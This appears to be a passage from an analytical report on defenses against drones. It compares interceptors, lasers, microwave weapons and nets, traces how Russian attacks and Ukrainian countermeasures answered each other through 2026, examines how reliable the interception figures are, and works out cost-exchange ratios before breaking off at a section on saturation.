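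Reported success rates for interceptor drones vary widely. President Zelenskyy gave an average of 68 percent, according to UNITED24 Media, while Litnarovych reports 95 percent in *Ukrainian Interceptor Drones Tear Through Russian Shahed Swarms With 95% Kill Rate*. But in one month of early 2026, interceptors flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed somewhat more than 1,500 drones, about one per four flights. The higher rates may leave out flights that never found a target. The per-flight rate is the better one for planning how many crews and interceptors to have ready. It implies about 420 flights to stop 100 drones, although an interceptor that finds no target may be able to land and fly again.

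Interceptor drones work best against propeller-driven Shaheds and reconnaissance drones. The Congressional Budget Office considers them less dangerous to bystanders than missiles, though wreckage and the attacking drone's warhead can still fall on people.

### Lasers

A laser heats one spot on the drone until the airframe breaks or the parts inside overheat. The beam arrives almost instantly, so the operator doesn't have to aim ahead of the drone. But it must stay on the same spot for tens of seconds, according to the Congressional Budget Office. At 10 to 30 seconds per drone, one laser could destroy two to six a minute under good conditions.

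In November 2026, Ukraine's Blysk laser shot down a jet-powered Shahed near a critical infrastructure site, according to presidential adviser Serhii Beskrestnov (Cook, 2026, *Laser shoots down Russian drone in world first, says Ukraine*). Blysk is a 4-kilowatt test system (Tyson, 2026, *Ukraine downs Russian jet-drone with cheap high-powered laser for the first time*) with a range of up to 1 kilometer (Cook, 2026). A drone flying straight over the laser at 500 kilometers per hour would be in range for about 14 seconds, and one flying directly at it would arrive in about 7. Either Blysk works faster than the Congressional Budget Office estimated, or the drone was flying well below its top speed. The kill shows that a small laser can destroy a jet drone, but a single case can't establish how often it would succeed.

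The US military has also used lasers operationally. In August 2026 it shot down three Mexican cartel drones in the Rio Grande Valley with the Army Multipurpose High Energy Laser, according to *US military uses laser to down 3 Mexican cartel drones near border* (Stone, 2026). Cartels mostly fly adapted consumer models, which are easier targets than a Shahed. Cook reports that US forces have acknowledged using lasers against drones in the Middle East and that Israel has used them in combat, particularly against Hezbollah. As recently as 2025, after more than $3 billion of US spending over a decade, no laser had reached full operational deployment, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *CNAS Report Calls for Urgent Investment in Counter-Drone Defenses*.

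In a June 2026 demonstration at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth destroyed one drone with a laser called LOCUST, according to *The Pentagon is testing lasers and microwaves to stop drone swarms* (Scoles, 2026). The Pentagon has also chosen five US bases for a trial of directed energy. Lasers were planned for the Cape Canaveral spaceport but had not been deployed as of September, according to *Laser Weapons Will Be Deployed At Cape Canaveral Spaceport* (Altman, 2026).

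Lasers need electricity instead of ammunition, but a 50-kilowatt laser draws about 150 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 120 American homes. Rain, fog and smoke scatter the beam. UAS Magazine's *Navy researchers demonstrate laser system that beams power and counter drones* reports a field test in adverse weather, so bad weather doesn't always rule lasers out. A beam that misses keeps going and can blind a person or damage a satellite. Lasers suit fixed sites that have good power and a clear view and face only a few drones at a time.

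### High-power microwaves

A microwave weapon sends out a burst of radio energy far stronger than a jammer's. The drone's wiring and circuits pick it up like antennas, and the resulting voltages disrupt or burn out its electronics. This works even if the drone has no radio, as with some fiber-guided and autonomous drones. Army Recognition notes that the beam covers a wide area and can disable several drones with one shot, whereas a laser has to track each one.

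The largest published results are from demonstrations:

- In August 2025, Leonidas, made by the US company Epirus, disabled all 61 drones flown against it, 49 of them with one pulse. The 49 included two types of drone.
- In June 2026, a US Army prototype based on Leonidas brought down a swarm of 12, according to Scoles.
- In November 2026, Morales (2026), in *Defense firm's EMP 'Dragon' weapon fries 51 jam-proof drones simultaneously*, reported that Turkey's Ejderha had disabled 51 drones at once.

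Epirus (2025) acknowledges that it arranged the first of these for spectators, and its account gives no distances. The drones also flew into a prepared zone. These results show that one pulse can disable dozens of drones, but they are weaker evidence of how such weapons would perform against a surprise attack from several directions. The Turkish army has already added Ejderha to its inventory, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *EJDERHA strengthens Türkiye's layered defense against emerging threats*, but this does not show that it has stopped drones in combat.

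Range is the main weakness of microwave weapons. The energy reaching the drone falls with the square of distance, so doubling the range takes four times the power. One solution is to carry the weapon close to the drones. Lockheed Martin says its MORFIUS X-Rotor, a reusable drone that carries a microwave weapon, can disable more than 50 drones in a mission, though UAS Magazine's *Lockheed Martin unveils reusable high-power microwave drone interceptor at Farnborough* reports that more testing is planned. Defenders also have to consider nearby electronics, and industry experts in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Reps* warn of damage to cell phone networks in cities.

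Microwaves work best against groups of small drones close to a site. A large one-way attack drone is harder to stop because it keeps moving after its electronics fail. If it is already diving at a building, it may still hit it even if it is disabled a few hundred meters away.

### Nets

A net tangles a drone's rotors and brings it down more or less intact. A person can fire the net from a shoulder-held launcher, or another drone can carry it. The Congressional Budget Office says the launcher must be within 300 feet of the target and the operator usually has to see the target. A Shahed flying at 185 kilometers per hour covers that distance in less than 2 seconds, so a person on the ground has almost no chance of netting it. Each launch stops one drone, and reloading takes time.

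Nets are cheap, need little training and drop the drone close to where they caught it, so they are useful against a slow or hovering consumer drone above a crowd, where bullets and missiles would be dangerous. A drone carrying a net can chase its target and catch it farther away, but it must be fast enough to keep up. If the captured drone has a warhead, it may still explode when it lands.

### What the weapons cost

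| Weapon | What the price buys | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | One missile | Over $3 million | C4ISRNet |
| NASAMS missile | One missile | Slightly over $1 million | C4ISRNet |
| Cheap surface-to-air missile | One missile | $20,000–30,000 | The New Voice of Ukraine |
| Interceptor drone | One drone | $3,000–5,000 | C4ISRNet |
| Sting interceptor | One drone | $2,000–2,500 | DroneXL |
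| Laser | One shot | About $3 | CBS News |

Prices for whole systems are harder to find. Unmanned Airspace reports that Epirus received a $43.55 million US Army contract that included two second-generation microwave systems, so each cost at most $21.8 million. The $74 million defense for one military base is the most expensive of five options the Congressional Budget Office priced. The cheapest costs $1.2 million, according to Defense Daily's *CBO Says Upfront Costs To Protect Military Installations From Drones*.

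The price of a shot is only part of the cost of stopping a drone. The $3 for a laser shot doesn't include the laser itself, and Cook describes the setup costs as huge. The price of an interceptor doesn't include the radar or the pilot. Defenders also pay for every miss, so stopping one drone can cost several times the price of a shot.

### Combining the layers

Defenders combine weapons so they can use the cheapest one likely to stop each drone. In Ukraine, Patriots and similar systems are meant for ballistic and cruise missiles. Guns and mobile fire groups target low-flying drones, and interceptor drones target those that fly too high for guns but aren't worth an expensive missile. Speaking to Breaking Defense, Pettyjohn recommended a similar order for swarms, in which other weapons first thin out the attack and microwave weapons then target the drones that reach the site.

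A second layer also gives the defense another chance to hit a drone. If an interceptor engages an early-model Shahed 25 kilometers out and misses, a gun crew has 8 minutes to get ready before the drone arrives. A Geran-4 covers that distance in 3 minutes, about as long as the crew Euromaidan Press described waited to learn whether it had hit its target.

Suppose 100 drones attack a site with three layers of defense, each of which stops 60 percent of the drones that reach it. The first layer lets 40 through, the second 16 and the third about 6. Without the first layer, about 16 would hit the site. The real result would probably be worse, because the second layer would face 100 drones instead of 40 and might run out of time or ammunition. The calculation also assumes that the layers fail independently. If they all rely on the same radar, a drone that the radar misses will get past all three.

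Ukraine has lost a layer of its air defense more than once. In early 2024, it ran short of missiles and relied heavily on truck-mounted machine guns. Drones got through and knocked out power grids, and hospitals worked in the dark, often without water, according to DroneXL (2025). In the summer of 2026, Russia's jet-powered drones were too fast for Ukraine's existing interceptor drones. Aircraft and other air defense weapons also shoot down jet-powered drones (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi (2026), in *A war of drones*), so losing the cheap interceptors meant relying more on scarcer weapons. By December, Ukraine was shooting down about 80 percent of the jet-powered drones, but its commander-in-chief called the remaining 20 percent "a bloody awful situation" (Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*).

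Strong lower layers of air defense can't make up for a weak upper layer. Ukraine intercepted only 8 percent of Russia's ballistic missiles from September to November 2026, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026). More guns and interceptor drones wouldn't help, because they can't reach these missiles. Each Patriot missile that a crew fires at a Shahed drone also leaves one fewer to use against ballistic missiles.

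### The decision to fire

A person or software has to match each drone to a weapon. In a demonstration near Ankara, the Turkish company Aselsan used a command center that connects jammers, a laser, a microwave weapon, 25-millimeter guns and an interceptor drone, according to Defense Advancement's *C-UAV Capabilities & Directed Energy Systems Validated in Live Trials*. When two fiber-guided drones approached, software assessed them and assigned them to Ejderha, the microwave weapon, without waiting for an operator to choose, Defence Industry Europe reports.

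Approving the shot is a separate step, and the people doing it can limit how many shots are fired. If 60 drones come into range within two minutes and a person takes 10 seconds to check each one, that person can approve only 12 shots in that time. Five people could approve all 60 if no two of them check the same drone. Extra people don't help when a single drone arrives too fast for anyone to check it.

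Defenders can give software more or less control over the decision to fire. The software may recommend targets and wait for an operator to approve each shot, or the operator may approve firing on a whole group of drones at once. A commander may also set limits in advance, such as an area, a height and a range of speeds, and let the software fire at anything within them unless someone stops it. This last arrangement keeps a person in charge only if that person has time to notice a mistake, and an operator with five seconds to veto 30 shots effectively does not.

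Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises a drone brigade, expects interceptors that launch automatically when radar detects a target and fly without a human pilot, according to DroneXL. Merops is less automated, because a pilot guides it to the target before the software takes over.

Two incidents in Texas in February 2026 show that people can also make mistakes when they decide what to shoot down. Customs and Border Protection fired LOCUST at what may have been a party balloon, according to Scoles. It hadn't coordinated with the Federal Aviation Administration, which closed the airspace around El Paso's airport. Stone reports that the closure lasted seven hours. Two weeks later, the US military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. Faster software wouldn't have prevented either mistake without better information about what was in the sky.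 It could also have repeated the mistake at every site that used it, whereas separate crews might have judged differently.

Automation in air defense has already contributed to deaths. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, and the Patriot crew had little time to question it. A Pentagon advisory board later found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software.

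Even a low error rate can be too high near an airport. If 500 friendly aircraft flew past each day and software mistook one in 10,000 for an attacker, it would fire on a friendly aircraft about every 20 days. Stricter rules for identifying a target would make these mistakes rarer but let more real attackers through. Ukraine closed its airspace to civilian flights in 2022, so its experience is a poor guide to how often an automated defense would endanger airliners in a country at peace.

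How much it is safe to delegate to software also depends on the weapon. Software could launch an interceptor drone and leave a person to approve the attack, as long as a working video link lets the pilot see the target and turn away. A microwave pulse can't be called back, and it may disable friendly interceptors in the beam. Epirus has shown its Leonidas microwave weapon disabling one of two drones flying close together, but sparing friendly drones during a large attack would be harder. Software can also be barred from firing at anything as large or fast as an airliner, which would prevent the worst mistakes but wouldn't protect a police drone or a small drone delivering medicine.

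## How attack and defense have answered each other in Ukraine

Russia and Ukraine are fighting two fairly separate drone contests. At the front, small drones attack soldiers and vehicles at ranges of up to a few tens of kilometers. Farther back, Russian one-way attack drones strike at cities and power stations. In both contests, one side introduces a new weapon or tactic and the other tries to counter it. A round here means the time between the first heavy use of a new weapon or tactic and a response that clearly reduces its effect.

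### At the front

Ukraine turned to FPV drones partly because it was short of artillery shells. It made 3,000 to 5,000 drones in 2022 and about 3 million in 2025, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower* (2026), and by early 2026 its factories could make more than 8 million a year. Russia built up its own production, and during 2023 both armies began flying FPV drones at individual vehicles and even individual soldiers.

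Both sides answered with jammers, which by early 2024 were common on vehicles and in trenches. Pilots moved to frequencies that the jammers didn't cover, and engineers then widened the jammers' coverage. These rounds were short because changing frequency takes only a different radio. According to Just Security, a jamming technique that works today may be useless by next month.

Ukraine can keep up with that pace when engineers work directly with combat units. The engineers get performance data from the front and send modified equipment back within weeks, and some brigades rework up to half of the drones they receive before using them. But Just Security also reports that units sometimes wait months for equipment that is outdated when it arrives.

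Some drones avoid radio jamming entirely because they are guided through a fiber-optic cable. Russian fiber-guided drones appeared at the front in the spring of 2024, and by the following winter Russian units were using them heavily against Ukrainian supply roads in the Kursk region. Ukraine fielded large numbers of its own in 2025. Onboard vision also spread from 2024, as both armies fitted some FPV drones with software that locks on to a target.

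Defenders responded to fiber-guided drones mostly with physical measures, such as shotguns, interceptors and nets. In early 2025 Russian troops hung netting over about 2 kilometers of road near Bakhmut, and Ukraine began covering its own supply roads that year. The nets came roughly a year after the first fiber-guided drones, a slow response by the standards of the front. But a net stops a small drone however the pilot controls it, so the attacker can't get past it by changing the radio or the software.

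Neither army publishes how many small drones it launches, so nobody can calculate an interception rate for the front. Ukraine counted 43,000 tactical drones neutralized in October 2026, so these defenses do stop a great many. The data on long-range drones are much better.

### More Shaheds, then interceptors

Russia began importing Shahed drones from Iran in 2022 and soon built them itself. Ukraine's first low-cost defense was mobile fire groups armed with machine guns, which saved missiles for harder targets. Overnight raids in 2023 and 2024 typically involved dozens of drones, according to *Ukrainian civilians face new threat from Russia's upgraded jet drones* (Kirichenko, 2026).

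Russia then launched far more of them. Launches rose from about 200 a week in September 2024 to more than 1,000 a week by March 2025, according to *Drone Saturation*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). The peak of about 1,100 a week was roughly eight times the average before September, which was 130. At that peak, the defense still held up well as a percentage, with nine in ten drones failing to hit a target, but successful hits reached about 110 a week, nearly 10 times the previous year's average.

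Russia also changed how it flew the drones in the spring of 2025. It launched them in groups, mixed in decoys that look like Shaheds on radar, and sent them along higher routes, according to a Texty analysis in Euromaidan Press' *Why Russian Shahed explosive drones increasingly evade Ukrainian air defenses*. The higher routes took them out of reach of many machine guns. Ukraine's interception rate slumped, but Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. VII* reports that it was back at 89 percent by July, even though Russia launched a record of almost 6,300 drones that month. The recovery was still incomplete, as CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* put the Shaheds' hit rate at 15 to 20 percent that autumn.

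Ukraine responded to the larger raids mainly with interceptor drones. Ukrainian units began using them at scale in 2024, after charities raised money to buy them, and began bringing down one-way attack drones with them in 2025, according to Gwara Media's *Interceptor drones destroyed over 1500 Russian drones launched to attack Ukraine* (2026). The National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine (2026) says the country built 100,000 interceptors in a year.

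By February 2026, about 17 months after Russian launches began to climb, interceptor drones accounted for more than 70 percent of the Shaheds destroyed over Kyiv, according to General Oleksandr Syrskyi, then commander-in-chief (Ukrinform, *Interceptor drones shot down over 70% of Shahed drones over Kyiv*). The following month, a two-person crew shot down 23 Shaheds in a single engagement.

Russia also tried smaller changes. By March 2026 some Shaheds were flying extremely low, according to NV's *Syrskyi*, whereas a year earlier they had flown high. Russia had also fitted drones with Starlink terminals so that operators could steer them over Ukraine, until the terminals were cut off in February. By May it had replaced them with modems that relay signals between drones, supported by ground stations along the Ukrainian and Belarusian borders. Maksym Skoretskyi, who heads electronic warfare for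 Ukraine's ground forces, says in Ukrainska Pravda's *The jet threat* (2026) that the signal reached up to 150 kilometers beyond the first relay and that operators could steer about 30 percent of Russian drones. Ukraine was jamming those links effectively, but this didn't stop the drones.

Russia's campaign with propeller-driven drones peaked in May 2026, when it launched nearly 7,500 drones. Ukraine's interception rate peaked at about 95 percent, according to The Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech* (2026).

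### Russia switches to jets

Russia had already fired a jet-powered Shahed at Ukraine in January 2024, the only documented use of the Iranian-made model, according to Ukrainska Pravda. It then seemed to lose interest, perhaps because of the price, which leaked documents put at $1.4 million each. Investigators first found wreckage of a Russian-built version, the Geran-3, in June 2025. Vivdych reports that Ukraine recorded only about 180 jet-powered drones in all of 2025.

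Once interceptors were catching most propeller drones, Russia had more reason to build faster ones. Ukrainian military intelligence says Russia developed the faster Geran-4, in use since May 2026, in response to the interceptors (Khomenko, 2026, *Ukraine's Intelligence Reveals Russia's New Jet-Powered Geran-4 Drone Built to Evade Interceptors*). That May, the agency put Russia's capacity for the Geran-4 and Geran-5 at up to 500 a month. In August it estimated output at about 3,000.

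*A war of drones*, an analysis of the year's launches by the Ukrainian data journalists at Texty, tracks the effect week by week. Russia launched around 350 jets in June and 1,500 in July, and the gap between drones launched and drones shot down began to widen. Russia launched more than 2,500 jets in August and 2,730 in September. Ukraine shot down only 50 to 60 percent of the jets over the summer, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, November 2, 2026* (2026), published by Critical Threats.

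The defense against ordinary drones seems to have suffered as well. In late September President Zelenskyy said Ukraine was downing an average of 70 percent of them in large raids, according to NV's *Ukrainian air defenses down record 84% of Russian jet Shahed drones* (2026). One possible reason is that crews and aircraft chasing jet drones weren't available to stop the others.

Ukrainian forces then shot down a steadily rising share of jet drones. In the week of November 22 to 28, they shot down 871 of 1,126, according to General Staff figures in h.ua's *Українські сили оборони знешкодили 83% російських БпЛА за тиждень 22–28 листопада* (2026).

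| Period (2026) | Jets stopped | Other drones stopped | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer | 50–60% | – | Critical Threats |
| September | 55% | 70% (large raids) | Fenbert; NV |
| October | 66% | 89% | Armed Forces of Ukraine |
| November 22–28 | 77% | 91% | h.ua |
| Early December | 80% | 95–100% | Fenbert |

New interceptors probably explain part of the recovery. The first jet-powered one, the Alexa Spatium, entered service on August 21, and Vivdych reports that Ukraine was field-testing four systems for catching jets by the end of that month. But commander-in-chief Mykhailo Drapatyi said at a press conference covered by Fenbert that, of the jets Ukraine has shot down, F-16 fighters downed 40 percent, and that Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles. Much of the improvement therefore depends on foreign aircraft and scarce ammunition, and Ukraine has only partly rebuilt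 the layer of cheap defenses that the jets got past.

The share of jets getting past the defense fell by about half between September and the November week, but the monthly number fell by only about a tenth because Russia was launching many more. In September about 45 percent of 2,730 jets got past, or roughly 1,230. In the November week 23 percent did, or 255 jets in seven days, which is equivalent to about 1,090 in a 30-day month.

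The week in November looks even worse when compared with May. If the peak interception rate of 95 percent had held all that month, about 375 of the 7,500 drones would have got through. About 325 drones of all types got through in that one week in November.

On August 20, after an overnight bombardment killed 15 people in Kyiv, a steady stream of these drones killed two more during the day, according to The Kyiv Independent. Across Ukraine, 95 percent more civilians were killed in October than a year earlier, according to United Nations figures that Fenbert cites. Ballistic missiles and other weapons contributed to that increase, so it can't all be attributed to the jets.

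Total launches fell after May, to under 6,000 in June and under 5,000 in July, and analysts disagree about why. *A war of drones* treats the fall as a sign that Ukraine had gained the upper hand. Kyle Glen, who monitors the campaign for the Centre for Information Resilience, told The Kyiv Independent that jets are more expensive and harder to build. Critical Threats attributes the fall to Russia needing fewer drones to do the same damage, and says Russia used the lull to stockpile for the winter. All three explanations could be partly right, but because Russia can stockpile during a lull, a quiet month doesn't prove that the defenders are winning.

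### How long the rounds lasted

The table gives approximate lengths. The dates at the front are the roughest, since equipment there changed unit by unit.

| New move | Heavy use began | Reply | Reply took effect | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-controlled FPV drones | 2023 | Jammers on vehicles and in trenches | By early 2024 | Up to a year |
| New radio frequencies | 2024 | Jammers with wider coverage | Repeatedly | About a month |
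| Fiber-guided FPV drones | 2024 | Nets over roads | 2025 | About a year |
| Mass Shahed launches | September 2024 | Interceptor drones | February 2026 | 17 months |
| Shahed decoys, group launches and high routes | Spring 2025 | Changes across Ukraine's air defenses | July 2025 | A few months |
| Starlink cutoff (a move against Russia) | February 2026 | Relays between drones | May 2026 | 3 months |
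| Jet-powered drones | July 2026 | Fighters and faster interceptors | November 2026, in part | 4–5 months |

Rounds were shortest when the reply was a change to radios or tactics, and longest when it needed new factories and trained crews. Ukraine had expected the jets, so the round against them is not the exception it appears to be. Counting from the first Geran-3 wreckage in June 2025, that round also took about 17 months to reach the rates of late November.

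*A war of drones* blames Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate the jets. An engineer on one interceptor program told The Kyiv Independent that the jets' slow introduction had given designers advance warning, and that prototypes fast enough to engage them already existed in August. If the engineer is right, the delay in Ukraine's response came mainly from deciding to mass-produce interceptors and then building them, and earlier orders could have shortened it.

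### How reliable the figures are

Nearly all these numbers come from one of the two armies. Russia's Defense Ministry said it destroyed 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November 2026, but neither side publishes how many Ukraine launched, so the claim can't be used to calculate an interception rate. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026), a monthly compilation of both sides' reports, describes the Russian data as heavily manipulated because pictures on social media show targets being hit. The pictures prove that some drones got through, but they don't by themselves show that the number destroyed is false.

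Ukraine publishes both launches and interceptions, but its agencies disagree. Taken together, the Air Force's daily reports for October 2026 show 84 percent of drones intercepted, while the General Staff's figure is 75 percent. The Air Force's total for drones launched is also about 300 lower. Critical Threats notes that the Air Force also counts decoys and some cheaper types. These may be easier to stop, which could explain the Air Force's higher rate, but counting more types should have given it a higher total.

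Claims about particular weapons are even less reliable. Ukraine's defense minister said that interceptors shot down more than 33,000 Russian drones of various types in March 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine says it shot down 33,000 Russian drones in March* (2026). Vivdych reports that this was roughly double the February total, which implies about 16,000 for February, but Syrskyi had put February at just over 1,500. The minister's count probably includes small drones at the front, so comparing it with Syrskyi's February figure could wrongly suggest that interceptors became 20 times as effective in a month.

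Kirichenko cites the same minister's claim that Ukraine's interception rate for strike drones doubled in the first four months of 2026. The rate was already above 50 percent, so it can't have doubled. The minister may have meant the number of drones that interceptors destroyed.

Decoys, which made up about half of Russia's launches in July 2025 according to Kyiv Dialogue, also distort the rate. Suppose Russia launches 50 armed drones and 50 decoys, and the defense stops 89 of the 100. If all 11 that get through are armed, the defense has stopped only 39 of the 50 armed drones, or 78 percent. Defenders would stop more armed drones if they could identify the decoys and let them pass.

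Counting unarmed drones can greatly lower the hit rate. The Institute for Science and International Security's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* calculates the hit rate for particular raids twice, once against all drones and once against armed ones. On days with 100 to 200 drones, 40 to 50 percent of all drones hit something, but 70 to 80 percent of the armed ones did. In some large raids deep into Ukraine, the rates fell to 5 percent of all drones and 8 percent of armed ones. These lower rates don't show that larger raids are easier to stop, because drones flying deep into the country pass more defenders, and small raids may more often have been aimed at towns near the front.

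Comparisons over time are safest when they use one agency's figures for one type of drone, as with the General Staff's rates for jets in October and late November. Owl Insight's rate for all of November, based on Air Force data, falls between those two at 73 percent (2,062 of 2,809 jets). But its count can't include every jet, because the General Staff recorded 1,126 in one week. Owl Insight's title refers to night-time attacks, which may explain the difference. It also lists more missiles shot down (at least 194) than launched (at least 159), so its missile totals need correcting.

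A single day's results are poor evidence of a trend. Ukraine stopped 146 of 174 jets (84 percent) in 12 hours on September 30, according to NV, but the rate for October as a whole was much lower. Ukraine has also published bad results, such as 55 percent for jets in September, which is a reason to believe that the fall and the recovery were both real, even if the exact percentages are off by several points.

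### Lessons for and against defense

The best evidence that defense can keep up is that Ukraine countered every major change in Russia's attacks, usually within months, while under attack and with a smaller military budget than Russia's. By May 2026 it was stopping about 19 of every 20 drones in the largest raids of the war up to that point. Few people could have expected this in early 2025, when CSIS recommended high-energy lasers as the next layer of Ukraine's defense and mentioned cheap interceptor drones only among other improvised measures.

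Ukraine's defenses also forced Russia into less convenient weapons. Jet drones burn fuel so quickly at top speed that on long flights they have to slow to about the speed of an ordinary Shahed, and interceptor drones can then catch them, according to Ukrainska Pravda. Oleksii Kolesnyk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Vivdych that jets are most effective at ranges of roughly 200 to 600 kilometers. Making Russia choose between speed and range helps Ukraine even when it doesn't shoot the drone down. Ukraine still needs its gun teams and first interceptors, because Russia continues to launch propeller drones in large numbers.

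Each new defense solved a specific problem. Machine guns worked until the drones flew higher, jammers until some drones no longer needed a radio, and interceptors until the drones flew faster. Missiles and fighter jets work against a wider range of targets, and Kolesnyk says a jet-powered drone is just another target for conventional air defenses, but Ukraine can't afford to use them against everything. About two months after Ukraine reached its highest interception rate of the war, Russia launched 1,500 jet-powered drones in a month.

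Russia is also using small, cheap cruise missiles such as the Banderol more often. According to Critical Threats, it used them in nine groups of strikes in July 2026 and 16 in October. Ukraine will therefore have to counter these missiles while it is still dealing with the jets.

Fast adaptation also depends on suppliers who may not be reliable, so a defender can design a good countermeasure in weeks and then be unable to build or operate it. Some Ukrainian units were stopping around 80 percent of jet-powered drones in October, but restrictions on US satellite services exposed how much they relied on American technology, according to Euronews' *Ukraine improves jet-powered drone interception rates, but Starlink disruptions threaten progress* (2026). Just Security reports that almost 89 percent of Ukrainian drone makers depend on Chinese components.

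Ukraine's experience does not automatically protect other countries. Kirichenko writes that in late May 2026, when Ukraine was stopping hundreds of drones in a night, one Russian drone entered Romania and hit a residential building, injuring two people. What Ukraine has learned is built into its software, crews, sensor network and factory practices, which a neighbor would need time to reproduce.

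### If AI shortened each round

Whether faster adaptation would help the attacker or the defender depends on which of them speeds up more. Suppose an attacker introduces something new every 12 months and the defender needs 5 months to reply. Before the reply, 45 percent of drones get through, and afterward 10 percent do. With a constant rate of launches, the average over the year is:

(5 ÷ 12) × 45% + (7 ÷ 12) × 10% ≈ 25%

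If AI halves both the time between the attacker's new moves and the time the defender takes to reply, the average stays at 25 percent. If it halves only the time between new moves, the average rises to 39 percent, because the defender spends most of the year catching up. If it halves only the time to reply, the average falls to 17 percent.

AI would probably first shorten the rounds of attack and defense that need only software changes. An attacker could update how drones recognize landmarks or coordinate their routes without changing the aircraft, and some of this has begun. According to Kirichenko, Ukrainian analysts say Russian drones now communicate with one another to map air defenses and fly around them. Better coordination could also remove a weakness that helps Ukraine today. A Ukrainian officer told Janes that when Russia launches hundreds of drones at once, they reach the target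 area at different times after flying 200 kilometers, which gives defenders time to react.

Defenders can update software too. Within hours, they could send every sensor and interceptor in the country a program that recognizes a new engine sound or predicts a jet's path. But they would first need recordings or wreckage of the new drone, while the attacker can prepare an update in secret and choose when to use it. Defenders could reduce that disadvantage by using AI to simulate the attacker's likely next moves and prepare responses in advance.

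Hardware rounds would shorten less as long as factories remain the bottleneck. In late September 2026, the head of Ukraine's presidential office, Kyrylo Budanov, said that interceptors designed for jets were already working in combat and that mass production was the challenge, according to NV. A better design tool wouldn't have solved that problem. Russia faces the same limit, but it went from a capacity of 500 jets a month to output of about 3,000 within three months. A country with prepared factories can therefore move quickly even without much help from AI.

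Using averages over a year also assumes that the war lasts long enough for the defender to respond. Russia introduced jet-powered drones gradually, so Ukraine had 13 months between the first Geran-3 wreckage and the surge of July 2026. In May, Russia was still launching only 10 to 12 a day, and Ukrainska Pravda quotes an air defense specialist who says Russia was experimenting to see what worked. An attacker who could do most of that testing in simulation might hold a new drone back until thousands were ready. Even if the defender then found a countermeasure in a week, the main attack would already be over.

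## Working out what the defense costs and when it is overwhelmed

A defense that works also has to be affordable, night after night. The basic sum allows for the shots that miss:

cost per kill = price of a shot ÷ chance that the shot succeeds

The cost-exchange ratio is the cost per kill divided by the price of the attacking drone. If it is above 1, the defender is spending more than the attacker. The table shows the ratio for a Shahed that costs Russia $35,000, using prices and flight counts from C4ISRNet. It generously assumes that a Patriot never misses.

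| Weapon | Price of a shot | Chance of success | Cost per kill | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | $3 million | 100% (assumed) | $3 million | About 85 |
| Interceptor drone, at Zelenskyy's average rate | $3,000–5,000 | 60% | $5,000–8,300 | 0.14–0.24 |
| Interceptor drone, kills per flight in one month | $3,000–5,000 | 24% | $12,600–21,000 | 0.36–0.60 |

The last row is pessimistic because some interceptors can land and fly again. Even so, the interceptor costs less than the Shahed. It would break even at a success rate of only 9 to 14 percent, so the cost advantage holds whichever of Ukraine's figures is right.

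Firing more interceptors at a drone raises the chance of stopping it, but the cost depends on how much time the defender has. Two $5,000 interceptors launched together, each with a 60 percent chance of success, stop the drone 84 percent of the time at a cost of $11,900 per kill. If the crew detects the drone early enough to see whether the first interceptor missed before launching the second, it gets the same 84 percent for $8,300 per kill, because it usually doesn't need the second.

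### What the ratio leaves out

The 85-to-1 ratio compares the price of the missile with the price of the drone. It leaves out the damage the drone would do, so it doesn't help a crew decide whether to fire. A Patriot with a 90 percent chance of success is worth firing at any drone likely to do more than about $3.3 million of damage, unless the crew will need the missile for a more serious threat.

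The cost of a kill relative to the price of the drone matters in a long war, where one side may run out of money first, but so does the size of each side's budget. Russia's economy is nearly ten times the size of Ukraine's, according to C4ISRNet. For the two countries to spend equal shares of their economies on this exchange, Ukraine's cost per kill would have to be about a tenth of the Shahed's price, or $3,500. Interceptor drones, at $5,000 to $8,300, are close to that but above it. Foreign aid makes up some of the difference.

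A low ratio can also hide a bad result, because it doesn't count the drones that get through. Suppose Russia launches 100 Shaheds, each of which will do $1 million of damage if it arrives. The defender sends one $5,000 interceptor at each, with a 60 percent chance of success. That costs $500,000, and 40 drones get through. Now add a second layer that fires one $25,000 missile at each of the 40, also with a 60 percent chance:

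| Defense | Spent on shots | Drones through | Cost per kill | Shots plus damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interceptors only | $0.5 million | 40 | $8,300 | $40.5 million |
| Interceptors, then missiles | $1.5 million | 16 | $17,900 | $17.5 million |

Although the second layer cuts the total loss by more than half, it more than doubles the cost per kill, so an official who judged the defense by its cost-exchange ratio would refuse to buy it.

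Crews and sensors also cost money whether or not anyone attacks. The $74 million system that the Congressional Budget Office priced for one base would add $740,000 to the cost of each kill if it stopped 100 drones in its lifetime, and $7,400 if it stopped 10,000. Ukraine's acoustic network cost just under €50 million, which is about €10,000 for each Shahed that Ukraine destroyed in October 2026 alone, and that figure falls with each further month of use. A country at peace does not face enough attacks to spread the cost this widely.

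The attacker can also shift the ratio by making armed drones more expensive to stop. C4ISRNet reports that decoys make up roughly a third of Russia's mass attacks. If crews can't tell decoys from armed drones, they have to shoot down three drones to stop two armed ones, which raises the cost of stopping each armed drone by half. Russia has also fitted some drones with rear-facing infrared lights to blind interceptor pilots, and armed others with air-to-air missiles. If a light halved an interceptor's chance of success, it would double the defender's cost per kill, and the attacker would pay only for the light.

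### Saturation

All of this assumes that the defender has a shot available for every drone. Saturation begins when that stops being true. For illustration, take a site that can attempt 40 interceptions before the drones arrive, each with an 80 percent chance of success. Its leakage is:

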